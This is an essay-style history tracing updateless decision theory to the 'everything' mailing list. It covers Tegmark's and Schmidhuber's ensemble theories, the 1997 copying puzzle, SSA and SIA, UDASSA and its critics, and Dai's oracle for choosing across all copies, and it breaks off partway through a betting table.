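# How updateless decision theory grew out of mailing-list debates about all possible universes

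## The idea that all possible universes exist, and the list that discussed it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the output that is best across all the worlds it cares about, without first setting aside those that conflict with its observations. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, published the theory on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. He had spent the previous eleven years on a mailing list that discussed what follows if every possible universe exists.

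### Two theories on which every universe exists

An ensemble theory is a theory on which every universe of some broad class exists. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1997), the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that this class includes every mathematical structure. By a structure he meant whatever a set of axioms describes, regardless of notation, and he counted it as existing mathematically if the axioms do not contradict each other. The proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron. Tegmark argued that a universe with a ratio of 1,996 is equally valid as mathematics, so anyone who holds that only the 1,836 universe is real must explain what singles it out. On his view, no such explanation is needed if both are real, along with universes that have other numbers of dimensions or entirely different equations.

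The price is that prediction becomes harder. If everything exists, an observer can no longer ask what will happen, only what he should expect to see. Tegmark's method begins with a "location", which has three coordinates: a structure *i*, an observer *j* within it, and an instant *t*. A location picks out what the mailing list came to call an observer-moment, one momentary state of one observer. The observer knows what he has perceived so far, Y, but not his location. To find the probability of perceiving X a short time later, he goes through all locations and counts those at which an observer perceives Y and then X:

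P(X | Y) ∝ Σ P(X | *i*, *j*, *t* + Δ*t*) × P(Y | *i*, *j*, *t*)

Each factor on the right is either zero or one, so the sum is a plain count, which he then scales so that the probabilities add up to one. (Where observers branch, as in the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, Tegmark added a factor for the chance of becoming each successor.)

The count treats all locations alike, but probability cannot be spread evenly over infinitely many locations. Probabilities must add up to one, while equal shares would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero. Tegmark acknowledged that his theory needs "some form of measure", a weight for each universe or observer-moment that is used like a probability. Members of the list debated for years which measure to use.

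The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, started from a narrower class. His universes are the computable ones, in which time advances in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describes the state at each step. He imagined a "Great Programmer" whose single program runs all other programs. It cannot run them one after another, because many programs never halt and the first of these would block the rest. It interleaves them instead, a technique that computer scientists call dovetailing:

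1. Put all programs in order, shortest first, and number them A1, A2, A3 and so on.
2. Give A1 every second step of the computer: steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.
3. Give A2 every second step of those that remain: steps 2, 6, 10 and so on.
4. Give A3 every second step of those that still remain: steps 4, 12, 20 and so on.
5. Continue in the same way for every program on the list.

The first eight steps therefore run A1, A2, A1, A3, A1, A2, A1, A4. In general, the *n*th instruction of program number *k* comes at step 2^(*k*−1) × (2*n*−1). Later programs run extremely slowly (the thousandth instruction of A10 comes at step 1,023,488), but every instruction of every program is eventually carried out. The inhabitants of a slow universe cannot notice the delay, because their clocks are part of the computation.

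Schmidhuber takes this seriously because running all universes requires less information than running one. The interleaving program is very short, but a program for one particular universe has to include that universe's noise, meaning every accident that the physical laws leave open, and most noise cannot be compressed much. He shows this by counting programs. There are so few short ones that fewer than one in 59,049 strings of a given length has a program more than ten symbols shorter than itself. A preference for simple explanations thus favours the whole ensemble over any typical universe in it.

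That argument concerns the ensemble as a whole and doesn't determine what an inhabitant of one universe should expect. To address this, Schmidhuber proposed weighting universes by the universal distribution, which gives the most weight to short programs. A later post to the list, *Re: Turing vs math*, argued that the dovetailer doesn't remove the need for such a weighting, because predictions about particular universes require a prior over them.

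### The copying question

Dai had come to the subject through a question about probability, which he posted on 20 September 1997 to the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) quoted it in full and answered it in *Re: copying related probability question*. In Dai's scenario, an experimenter puts a volunteer to sleep and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact duplicate of the volunteer and wakes both in identical rooms. If it lands tails, he wakes the volunteer without making a duplicate. Nobody who wakes can tell whether he is the original. Dai asked how probable it is that someone who wakes is the copy, how probable it is that the coin landed heads, and what the original should say about the coin once the experimenter tells him that he is the original.

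People usually approach such problems with Bayesian updating, replacing their earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what they have observed. Here it is hard to say what the subject has observed, because he would wake in a room whether the coin landed heads or tails. He also needs a rule of anthropic reasoning, which tells him what to conclude from the fact that he exists as an observer of a certain kind. Two such rules dominate the literature.

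Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a set called your reference class. If that class contains only the people in the experiment, heads keeps its probability of 1/2. Given heads, you are equally likely to be either person, so the probability that you are the copy is 1/4. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you take your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. You multiply the 1/2 for heads by two observers and the 1/2 for tails by one, so heads is twice as probable as tails.

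| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You are the copy | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The coin landed heads | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The coin landed heads, given that you are the original | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Dai listed both sets of numbers in his question. Yudkowsky chose the set with heads at 1/2, arguing that the subject has learned nothing about the coin. In a message later the same day, Dai (1997) defended 2/3 by starting from the bottom row. Suppose someone knows that he is the original, and then hears that while he slept a coin toss decided whether to boil a glass of water. He should clearly say 1/2 for heads. Dai held that the original should also say 1/2 if the coin decided whether to make a duplicate in another room, because in both cases it only rearranged matter that he cannot see.

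If the coin lands heads, half the people who wake are originals, so "heads and original" has half the probability of heads. Under Dai's premise it also has half the probability of "original", so "heads" and "original" are equally probable. Copies exist only if the coin lands heads, so "copy" has half the probability of heads too. "Original" is therefore twice as probable as "copy". Since these two probabilities sum to 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3, and heads has probability 2/3.

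Yudkowsky did not accept the premise. He thought a coin that could have cloned you differs from one that could have boiled water, because in the cloning case, learning that you are not a clone is evidence about how the coin landed. Dai admitted that his own answer has an odd consequence. The subject says 1/2 before he falls asleep and 2/3 when he wakes, although he expected all along to wake this way. Dai replied that the rival answer is no less odd, because if a slight defect in the copying process lets the original recognise himself, the original goes from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight.

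Hal Finney (1997), a programmer who had welcomed Dai to the list, tried to settle the matter by counting people over repeated runs. Six flips that alternate between heads and tails leave eight people, and averaging their histories gave 1/4, 1/2 and 49/160, close to the SSA column. Finney then realised that he had neglected lopsided sequences. Six heads in a row has a probability of only 1/64, but it produces 64 people who have all seen six heads. This correction favoured Dai, but Dai did not accept the argument. He pointed out that if the experimenter kills each clone at the end of a run, the long-run frequencies change radically, while the probabilities within a single run should stay the same.

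On 22 September, Dai (1997) considered a bet offered to an original who gives heads a probability of 1/3. The original would think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. But the coin is fair and every run contains exactly one original, so the experimenter makes an average of 75 cents per run. That looks like a straightforward argument for 1/2 in the bottom row and hence for SIA. Finney objected that cloning changes what a gain or a loss is worth, so it may be rational to accept a bet on which the other side expects to profit. Bostrom (1997) added on 27 September that this depends on the clones' utility functions, since they may or may not value money that goes to another clone. If so, we cannot infer what a copied person believes from the bets he accepts without first knowing what he wants for the other copies.

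Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, also questioned the reference class. Dai (1997), on 23 September, had considered it a virtue of the copying problem that the class clearly consists of your potential clones. He also noted that answering 2/3 amounts to applying "something like the self-indication axiom". Bostrom replied, in a passage that Dai (1997) quoted on 27 September, that the world also contains people who have nothing to do with the experiment, and that these "outsiders" belong to the class too. Including them changes SSA's answer. With *N* outsiders in the class, SSA gives heads a probability of (2*N* + 2)/(3*N* + 4), which is 1/2 with no outsiders, 4/7 with one, and very nearly 2/3 with a few hundred. SSA's answer to the copying question therefore depends on who is included in the class, and a wide class makes it nearly agree with SIA. Dai still called the choice of class "a serious problem"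 in *no need for anthropic reasoning* in 2001.

### The list and its members

The mailing list grew out of an exchange on the Extropians list on 15 January 1998. That morning Anders Sandberg (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, pointed the Extropians to Schmidhuber's paper, in a thread that Dai had started four days earlier. Dai (1998) replied that afternoon and compared the paper with Tegmark's. He found the two papers similar and complementary, although neither refers to the other. He wrote that the idea that all possible universes exist was probably not new, and recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had mentioned it without knowing what to make of it. Dai thought the realisation that the idea has consequences was new, but he doubted that the Extropians list was the right place to pursue them.

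By evening he had a list of his own to offer. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, suggested five questions:

- What is the set of all possible universes?
- What is a reasonable prior or posterior distribution for the universe that one is in?
- Why do we believe that past and future are both non-random, but the future more random than the past?
- Before observing anything, should we expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many?
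- How can we, and how should we, predict the future and "postdict" the past?

All five questions are about what to believe rather than what to do, and none is about artificial intelligence, although Dai had posted to the Extropians in September 1997 under the title "tunneling through the Singularity". The subject of choice soon came up in a thread called "probability and decision theory", which he had opened by 15 March 1998.

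The announcement named three papers as a basis for discussion: Tegmark's, Schmidhuber's, and Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. The doomsday argument uses your place in the order of human births to draw a conclusion about how many humans will ever live. If you treat yourself as a random draw from all humans, any particular early birth rank is a thousand times more probable in a future where few people ever live than in one where a thousand times as many do. Learning that your rank is early therefore raises the probability that humanity will end early. The argument applies SSA, and Bostrom held that it has its full strength only if the world contains no outsiders.

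Bostrom and Finney both joined. Maloney (1999) revived a thread from February 1998 in *Re: predictions* and remembered Bostrom, Finney and Dai as its main contributors. Other participants over the years were the physicist Jacques Mallah, the logician Bruno Marchal, and Russell Standish, who later wrote a book summarising much of the discussion. Schmidhuber himself presented a new paper, "Algorithmic Theories of Everything", in December 2000 in *on formally describable universes and measures* (2000). In April 2007 he sent the list a copy of his comments to Tegmark on the difference between mathematics and computation, in *Re: measure problem* (2007).

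That difference had already led to a quarrel on the list. An onlooker, in *Existence vs non-existence*, thought that Tegmark's ensemble and Schmidhuber's were much the same, since one can "more or less" match programs with mathematical objects. Marchal (2001), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, argued that the dovetailer generates all the uncountably many real numbers, because it produces longer and longer opening stretches of each. Schmidhuber called this nonsense because the dovetailer has only countably many outputs. Each was right in his own sense of "generate". Whether the universes are countable matters for measure, because one can give every program a positive weight and still have the weights add up to one, but with uncountably many universes, most must individually get a weight of zero.

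The list's early work on measure also bore on the copying question. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) set out four ways of weighting observer-instants. One gives every instant the full weight of the world that contains it, and another divides that weight equally among the world's instants. If two worlds have equal weight, and one contains two observers and the other contains one, full weighting gives 2/3 to the world with two observers, as SIA does, while division gives 1/2, as SSA does with a class of potential clones. Dai had argued for 2/3 nine months earlier, but he now immediately rejected full weighting because simple worlds with enormous numbers of observers would outweigh everything else. Dividing the weight avoids this problem, but it requires counting the observers in each world, and therefore deciding what counts as an observer. His other two proposals weighted the instants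 directly, by program length, an approach he developed in 1999 into the theory later known as UDASSA.

### What a choice changes

In an ensemble of universes, deciding how to act is harder than making predictions. On the standard account of rational choice, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the act would bring about the outcome, while evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act.

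Both were made for a world in which some outcomes happen and others do not. Consider a driver in fog who wonders whether to slow down. Schmidhuber's computer runs many programs that contain this driver, with the same memories and the same fog in front of him, and that differ only in what comes next. He slows down in some of them but not in others, and some of each end in a crash. Schmidhuber remarked that, from the outside, universes never split. Different algorithms just give identical results for a while and then diverge. Slowing down does not start or stop any of these programs, so the crashes take place somewhere whatever the driver does.

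Even if he cares only about his own universe, he cannot say which one it is, because his evidence up to this moment is the same in all of them. It is also not obvious that he should ignore the others. In February 1998 Dai and Bostrom discussed an arrangement between an experimenter and an assistant that seemed to produce money from nowhere. In *Re: another paradox and a solution*, Bostrom explained that if all superposed quantum states exist, the arrangement kills some instances of the experimenter and divides their money among the survivors and the assistant's instances. Whether it is a good deal depends on how the experimenter values the instances who die.

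The driver can give a more promising reply by appealing to measure, which takes the place of probability in expected-utility calculations. He can accept that crashes happen somewhere and still want them to have little weight, and slowing down should reduce the total weight of the universes in which someone exactly like him crashes. But Schmidhuber assigns weights to programs, and a program's text determines everything that happens in its universe, including what the driver does. In Tegmark's ensemble, the axioms determine all of this. Saying that slowing down reduces the weight of crashes requires comparing the actual ensemble with the one that would have existed had the driver chosen otherwise, but on either theory there is only one ensemble, and it could not have been different.

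## Weighing observer-moments by program length

In November 1998 the physicist Jacques Mallah proposed that the list base its measure on counting conscious computations. Suppose a computer runs all programs at the same speed. Mallah would count the conscious computations each program carries out as time goes to infinity, and weight experiences by these totals. Exact duplicates count separately. If 900 people are named Bob and 100 are named Tom, nine in ten observations belong to a Bob, even if the Bobs are all identical. Lifespans matter too. If the Bobs lived only a thirty-sixth as long as the Toms, there would be one Bob observation for every four Tom observations.

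Dai objected that the totals depend on the choice of computer. A quantum computer would simulate quantum universes much faster than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer, so it would give the inhabitants of those universes a larger measure. Mallah agreed but did not think this was a problem for his approach. He held that even if everything exists, anyone making predictions must still choose how to count, and that his choice was at least simple.

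Counting also requires a definition of what to count. On 14 January 1999, Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, asked the list about two computers that independently run the same AI program on the same inputs. If running the program contributes to the measure of conscious experience, two computers should contribute twice as much as one. But if the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation, there is only one computation but there are two copies of the information. Dai leaned towards counting information, because nobody had formally defined when a physical system runs a given computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information either.

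Someone else suggested that it matters only whether a program runs, not how many times. Dai answered, in a passage Finney quoted on 15 January, that if everything exists, every experience would then have the same measure. That is possible only if there are finitely many experiences.

### A universe and a way to find someone in it

Dai's own answer seems to date from 21 January 1999, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Six days earlier he had recommended that everyone on the list read a textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. In an August 1998 message about the doomsday argument, Finney had already suggested that the universal distribution might supply a prior over universes for such puzzles. Dai applied the distribution to observer-moments instead.

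To do this, he needed to treat an observer-moment as a string. Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, gave the fullest account of how this might work. Take a man who is eating chocolate ice cream and listening to Beethoven's Fifth on his thirtieth birthday. Scan his brain, remove every detail that makes no difference to the experience, and write down the remaining pattern in some standard format. The result is a very long string of bits, *x*, and its measure is

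m(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over all programs *p* that output *x*,

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. If you feed a universal computer with coin flips, 2^(−|*p*|) is the chance that the first |*p*| flips spell out the program *p*. The formula therefore gives the chance that a random input makes the computer output *x*. (The programs have to be self-delimiting, so that no program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the chances could add up to more than one.) Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, suggested picturing every world as an infinite string in which the first *n* bits carry information and the computer ignores the rest. A world with a small *n* takes up a larger share of all the strings.

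The other half of the theory is the absolute self-selection assumption, a sampling rule under which you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, each with probability proportional to its measure. Finney's web page *Summary of UDASSA* describes the rule as an extension of Bostrom's self-sampling assumption from observers to observer-moments. The name UDASSA combines the initials of the two halves.

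A complete description of someone's experience is enormous, so it is not obvious that a short program could output it. Dai suggested that such a program would have two parts. The first computes a universe, and the second, which Finney called the interpretation program, extracts the experience from the first part's raw output. The interpretation program has to encode where and when the brain exists, how large it is, how its neurons are arranged, and which faint traces at the smallest physical scale count as a neuron firing. If the two parts are *n* and *m* bits long, the universe contributes 2^(−(*n*+*m*)) to the measure of the observer-moment.

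Finney estimated that about 300 bits are enough to locate a brain-sized piece of space in the visible universe, since they can distinguish some 10^90 places. He thought the whole interpretation program might be less than 1,000 bits long, whereas the observer-moment would take up at least gigabytes. The table uses 1,000 bits for the interpretation program and one gigabyte for the observer-moment to compare two sources of the same observer-moment: a universe with simple laws, and a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and so eventually prints a number whose digits are *x*. The lengths of the two universe programs are made up for illustration.

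| | Universe with simple laws | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Program for the universe | 500 bits | 50 bits |
| Program that locates the observer | 1,000 bits | 8,000,000,000 bits |
| Total length | 1,500 bits | 8,000,000,050 bits |
| Contribution to the measure | 2^(−1,500) | 2^(−8,000,000,050) |

If only the length of the universe program mattered, the counting program would outweigh the universe with simple laws by a factor of 2^450, and everyone should conclude that they live in a list of numbers. Dai's rule reverses this because the counting program prints every number, and the only way to specify which one is *x* is to write out *x* in full.

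Finney applied the same reasoning to a vat of water nine days after Dai's proposal. In the time it takes a neuron to fire, billions of molecules collide in every neuron-sized region of the vat, and some selection of these collisions matches the activity of his brain exactly. But a program that picked out the right collisions would have to contain something like a full simulation of his neurons, so the vat contributes almost nothing to the measure of his mind. This view replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the vat is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to a given mind's measure.

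In a message that Finney quoted in June 1999, Dai cited this proposal as a computational theory of consciousness that does not need to define what it takes to run a computation. Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, explained the appeal of such a theory with three claims that seem true but cannot all be: which program a physical system runs is a matter of interpretation, running the right program creates a conscious being, and whether a conscious being exists is an objective fact. Finney preferred to give up the first claim, because the mapping from Einstein's brain to his mind is much simpler than one from a sofa to his mind. He still found it odd that surrounding noise should diminish a mind, since consciousness seems to be an inner quality and nothing within a string indicates whether it stands alone or in a heap of rubbish.

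### Size, speed and copies

The rule has the strange consequence that large brains have more measure than small ones, and slow brains more than fast ones, because they are easier to locate. On a simple grid, locating an observer who shrinks to a thousandth of his volume takes about ten more bits, so his measure falls by a factor of about a thousand. Finney tentatively accepted this and noted that uploading oneself to a tiny, fast computer may be equivalent to "taking a large chance of dying".

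He also thought that making more copies of an observer-moment raises its measure. How much it rises depends on the programs. For example, in Dai's copying question of 1997, an experimenter duplicates a sleeping volunteer if a coin lands heads. Suppose that specifying how the coin landed takes one bit. If it then takes the same number of bits to locate each of the three people who might wake (two after heads, one after tails), all three have the same weight and the probability of heads is 2/3, as under SIA. But if a program needs an extra bit to pick out one of the two people after heads, each of them has half the weight of the person who wakes after tails, and the probability of heads is 1/2, as under SSA.

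Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* applies this reasoning to Sleeping Beauty, a related puzzle in which the experimenter wakes one person once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erases her memory in between. Rice could not tell which count of bits was right. The page also raises the more basic problem that wakings which feel exactly the same are all the same string *x*, and the measure of *x* alone does not give a probability for the coin. To get one, you have to go back to the separate programs and work out how much each world contributes to that measure. The theory therefore doesn't settle the question that had brought Dai to the subject, unless someone can find out what the shortest programs look like.

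### What Finney hoped to explain

By 2005 the theory's main advocate was Finney. His summary of 10 July, *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005), divided it into an account of what exists and an account of how we relate to it. In the first, everything that exists is an information object, including integers, universes, computer programs and observer-moments, and the universal distribution gives each object its measure. The second was a principle that he called vague: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He conceded that this seems to imply that you might have been a table or the number 3, and he restricted the comparison to objects of roughly our own nature and complexity.

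The principle was mainly supposed to explain why the world is orderly. People on the list often discussed universes like ours except that rabbits occasionally fly. A program for such a universe has to contain the ordinary laws as well as the exceptions. If the exceptions take 100 bits to state, the universe has 2^(−100) times the measure of the same universe without them, so we should not expect to live there.

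In October 1999 Finney had pointed out a flaw in this argument. Schmidhuber's dovetailer, which runs all programs in turn, is a very short program, and its output includes every universe with flying rabbits. Saying that the dovetailer creates many universes rather than one would require an objective test of what counts as a single universe. Finney preferred Dai's rule, under which the dovetailer gives these universes no advantage. Locating one of them in the dovetailer's output takes at least as many bits as writing a program for it directly.

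Finney also drew predictions from the theory. The laws of physics and the initial conditions should fit into a fairly simple program, and a much simpler program should not produce observers nearly as easily. The universe should not be much bigger than human life requires. Neither aliens nor conscious animals should vastly outnumber humans. The whole future should not contain vastly more people than are alive today, which is a version of the doomsday argument.

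Dai had not intended the sampling rule for this purpose. In January 1999, in a passage that Finney quoted, he had compared it to the deal in a card game. Once you have seen your hand, the distribution it came from helps explain why you got those cards, but it no longer helps you play. Dai held that measure might likewise explain why you are a human and not a bug-eyed alien, but that you can draw no new conclusions from having been randomly selected, because you already know who you are. Finney replied that explaining an outcome by its probability makes sense for someone who plays many hands, but we live only once. He was richer and better educated than most people alive, and could not see how random selection explained that. Dai said he was puzzled by his own good fortune too, but noted that he could have been far less typical, such as a mind formed for an instant by bouncing air molecules.

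If Dai was right about the sampling rule, the theory accounts for the experience you are having but gives you no reason to expect few aliens. Dai wrote that he preferred, at least intellectually, to say that you should expect to experience exactly what you are experiencing now.

### Trouble with the universal distribution

Five days after his summary, Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) listed the difficulties he knew of. No program can compute the universal distribution exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output. At first he thought this merely inconvenient, since longer computation gives better approximations. He had spent much of the previous day arguing that nobody can interact with anything infinite, but as he wrote, it struck him that if measure governs what we experience, then we experience the effects of an uncomputable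 formula.

Another difficulty is that every universal computer defines its own universal distribution. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of some fixed length *c*, so the probabilities that two of these distributions assign to a string differ by at most a factor of 2^*c*. Schmidhuber relied on this theorem in October 1999, when he told the list that a perverse choice of computer can create a few exceptions to the rule but "cannot bend the rule". Mallah's counting has no comparable limit, since a faster computer's advantage can keep growing. But even a ten-bit translation program allows a factor of 1,024, which is enough to reverse a prediction about a coin. Finney observed that if heads is more probable under one computer and tails under another, they cannot both be right. He hoped that one computer would someday turn out to be the natural standard, but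 admitted that this seemed relatively unlikely.

Finney was more troubled by a problem he credited to Dai. In the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event. A program for such a universe can be short, because it follows every branch and needs no random numbers, but any particular observer is a tiny part of the result. Finney guessed that locating that observer might take 2^100 bits, or about 10^30, while a description of the observer-moment might need only 10^10. A program that wrote out the experience in full would then be far shorter, and a many-worlds universe would contribute practically nothing to anyone's measure.

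Finney saw two possible solutions and liked neither. The first was that most branches somehow contain the same people, including the members of the list. The second was that many-worlds is false and each quantum event has only one outcome. But a program for that universe would have to include all the random outcomes, which would make it enormous, unless a short pseudo-random number generator produced them. In that case, a theory about all possible universes would have led to a single deterministic one, in which a small seed at the beginning settled everything that has ever happened.

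### The aliens' black box

Dai's objection in the same week, in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), concerned what the theory could ever learn. In Dai's story, aliens offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it will eventually stop. No computer program can do this for all programs. The aliens explain that not all laws of physics are computable and provide a free sample that answers one query an hour. Scientists test it every way they can think of and find no fault. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its builders programmed it with UDASSA, which gives such a box a probability of zero, so it attributes every correct answer to chance.

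Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, replied that no finite mind could have evidence that distinguishes an uncomputable process from one that merely exceeds the mind's own resources. He also forwarded a suggestion from his colleague Moshe Looks that the AI could believe in a box that works for programs up to some length *S*. Dai answered that the AI would give this a probability of about 2^(−*S*). Knowing which programs of up to *S* bits halt is equivalent to knowing the first *S* binary digits of the probability that a random program halts, and no program much shorter than *S* bits can produce those digits. Even after tests had shown that the box works up to length *S*, however large, the AI would give a probability of only 2^(−100) to its working for programs 100 bits longer. A person would trust the box much more, so the AI and the person would disagree even about finite tests, which Goertzel's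 point about uncomputable processes doesn't address. Goertzel accepted the figures, but concluded that algorithmic information theory was the wrong way to formalise induction and that another way might work.

A more powerful computer does not solve the problem. A distribution that allows for halting oracles still excludes devices that solve the halting problem for machines with those oracles, and so on up the hierarchy. Dai had previously proposed to avoid this hierarchy by basing the measure on an object's shortest description in formal set theory instead of its shortest program. Each description of length *l*, in an alphabet of *n* symbols, would contribute *n*^(−*l*). This measure gives halting oracles some weight, but it still assigns zero to a device that can decide the truth of every statement in set theory, because such a device has no finite description. Dai thought such a device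 was very unlikely but not impossible.

Finney first replied that anyone who really believes in the universal distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating, and has no more reason to consider the alternative than to consider a formula that is obviously both true and false. The next day he conceded that, unless we are absolutely certain that halting oracles cannot exist, Dai's story suggests we should not base the multiverse on the universal distribution. I find no argument from him that we could be so certain.

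### The ten-sided die

Dai gave his reasons for leaving the theory in two messages dated 26 September 2007, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Part 1, he argues against the sampling rule with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has destructively scanned your brain and uploaded it to a computer, where he holds you prisoner. He tells you that you have no hope of escape, but that he will support your spouse and children if you win a game. He will throw a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you must guess whether it landed on 0. If it does, he will make 90 duplicates of you before you answer. The copies run in parallel, and since the simulations are identical and deterministic, all 91 of you must give the same answer. The nine copies in the universes where the die landed on another number must give the same answer too.

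The ten universes contain 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the universe with the 0. The sampling rule therefore implies that, just before you answer, you should be 91 per cent confident that the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because this supports his family in nine universes and "yes" supports them in only one. The number of copies in each universe does not affect the outcome he cares about.

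He concluded that decisions should depend on the measure of the outcomes one cares about, not the measure of one's own observer-moment. He thought the sampling rule seems natural because nobody has yet copied a mind. Until someone can, the two measures rise and fall together, so one can use either.

A reader of the repost objected that 0.91 need not be wrong, as long as you remember that your family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. The objection is fair. If the scientist gave every copy a dollar for a correct answer, "yes" would earn $91 across the ten universes and "no" would earn $9, so the sampling probability would be a good guide. The example shows that you cannot use the probability to choose until you have also said what you want for the copies, as Bostrom had observed about bets in 1997. It does not show that the probability is false. But once you know the measure of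 each outcome and what you want, you can choose without the sampling probability, and it is hard to see why a defender would still need it.

Another reader questioned whether the universal distribution gives 0.91. If specifying which copy you are takes an extra log₂ 90 bits, about 6.5, the 90 copies add little measure and the probability of a 0 stays near the die's 1/10. That would remove the conflict in this case, but the sampling rule would remain vulnerable in cases where copying does increase measure. Finney had considered this effect of copying a feature of the theory.

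Part 2, which Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, posted the same morning, turns to the universal distribution and makes four points:

1. There are infinitely many universal computers, and nobody knows what could even justify treating one of them as special.
2. Computation is only a small part of mathematics. Dai had learned how small from a textbook by the logician Hartley Rogers. Unless we are sure that uncomputable structures don't exist, we need a measure that gives them some weight when we make decisions.
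3. The measure based on set theory covers more of mathematics, but it requires a choice between set theories, and some structures that might exist may not be describable as sets.
4. Without the sampling rule, nobody needs an objective measure to sample from. The measures that matter are those of outcomes, and one can read them as statements of how much one cares.

The last point matters most. The other three show that every known candidate for an objective measure is arbitrary or too narrow, which would be a reason to keep searching if the theory required one, but Dai's argument in part 1 means it doesn't. He still described the theory as a "stepping stone towards a more general rationality", and worried that someone might build it into an AI that could then never believe in uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. Marchal replied within about an hour that he roughly agreed but found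 this worry mysterious, since even simple formal systems of arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist.

### Later supporters and critics

The idea reappeared on 2 April 2011 in Paul Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. Christiano, a computer scientist who was apparently unaware of the earlier discussion, proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. Rice's page records Dai's comment that this had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning "until I gave it up in favor of UDT". Christiano added a note that the idea was exactly the same as Dai's and that it was a shame the arguments were not better known. He claimed to have added only a more concrete plan for calculating the probabilities of quantum outcomes, the problem on which Finney had been stuck.

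Interest since then has centred on infinite worlds. If a universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, helping any finite number of them leaves both totals infinite, so it is unclear why one act is better than another. UDASSA avoids this because the measures of all observer-moments add up to at most one. Imagine an endless row of numbered rooms with one person in each, and a code that uses one bit for room 1, three bits each for rooms 2 and 3, five bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. Room 1 gets a weight of 1/2, the next two rooms share 1/4, the next four share 1/8, and the weights of all the rooms add up to exactly one. David Matolcsi applied the theory to this problem in *Infinite ethics and UDASSA*, which appeared on 28 May 2026 according to LessWrong's *UDASSA* page.

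The theory gives some people much more weight than others. In the example, the person in room 1 has about 275 billion times the weight of the person in room 1,000,000, although their lives may be identical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this a central complaint in a long assessment of the theory in November 2021. He thought the universal distribution might well be a good prior over hypotheses about the world, but doubted that it helps much with the question of who in the world one is. He granted that the theory handles infinities better than SSA or SIA. But nobody knows the shortest program for any human experience, and Carlsmith saw no guarantee that it would divide neatly into a universe and a way of finding someone in it. He considered claims about what the theory implies for large brains or for copies to be mostly guesses.

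He also tested it with a bet. Someone wakes twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, remembers no other waking, and cares only about the present one. Under one simple way of coding the room numbers, she should be 75 per cent confident that she is in room 1. She should then accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, since its expected value appears to be $5. But she accepts it in both rooms, so she always loses $40 in total.

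## Choosing for every copy of yourself at once

The bettor in Carlsmith's example would have avoided her loss by comparing the result of accepting in both rooms with the result of declining in both. She would not have needed to know how likely she was to be in room 1. Dai proposed this way of choosing in 2001, more than six years before he told the list why he had abandoned UDASSA.

### The oracle

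In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, posted on 15 February 2001, Dai asked how something without a mind could make use of a theory on which all universes exist. Most proposals for the reference class admit only sentient observers, so a non-sentient machine cannot treat itself as a random draw from the class. Dai imagined an oracle of this kind that answers questions people send it. Its builders have given it a goal, such as maximising some definition of social welfare. It deals with each question in three steps:

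1. It simulates all possible worlds and searches them for instances of itself that have significant measure and are about to answer this question.
2. For every possible answer, it works out roughly what would happen across all the worlds if every one of these instances gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer with the best result, as judged by its goal.

The oracle makes its choice without working out which instance it is. Dai thought that sentient beings could follow the same procedure, and gave the example of a bet on a coin that someone has already tossed. The coin landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and your instances in all of them have the same experiences. You compare what happens if all your instances accept the bet with what happens if they all decline, instead of estimating the probability of heads.

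Dai gave no stakes for the bet, so suppose it pays you $3 on tails and costs you $2 on heads, and the two kinds of world have equal weight. If all your instances accept, you gain $3 in half the worlds and lose $2 in the other half, for an average gain of 50 cents. If they all decline, you gain nothing, so you should accept.

So far this is ordinary expected value under another description. The difference appears when the worlds contain different numbers of instances, as in Dai's copying question of 1997, where two people wake after heads and only one after tails. Suppose the experimenter offers the same bet to everyone who wakes, and you want the total winnings to be as large as possible:

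| | Total after heads | Total after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts, and he pays each person separately | −$4 | +$3 | −$0.50 |
| Everyone accepts, and he pays once per run | −$2 | +$3 | +$0.50 |
| Everyone declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

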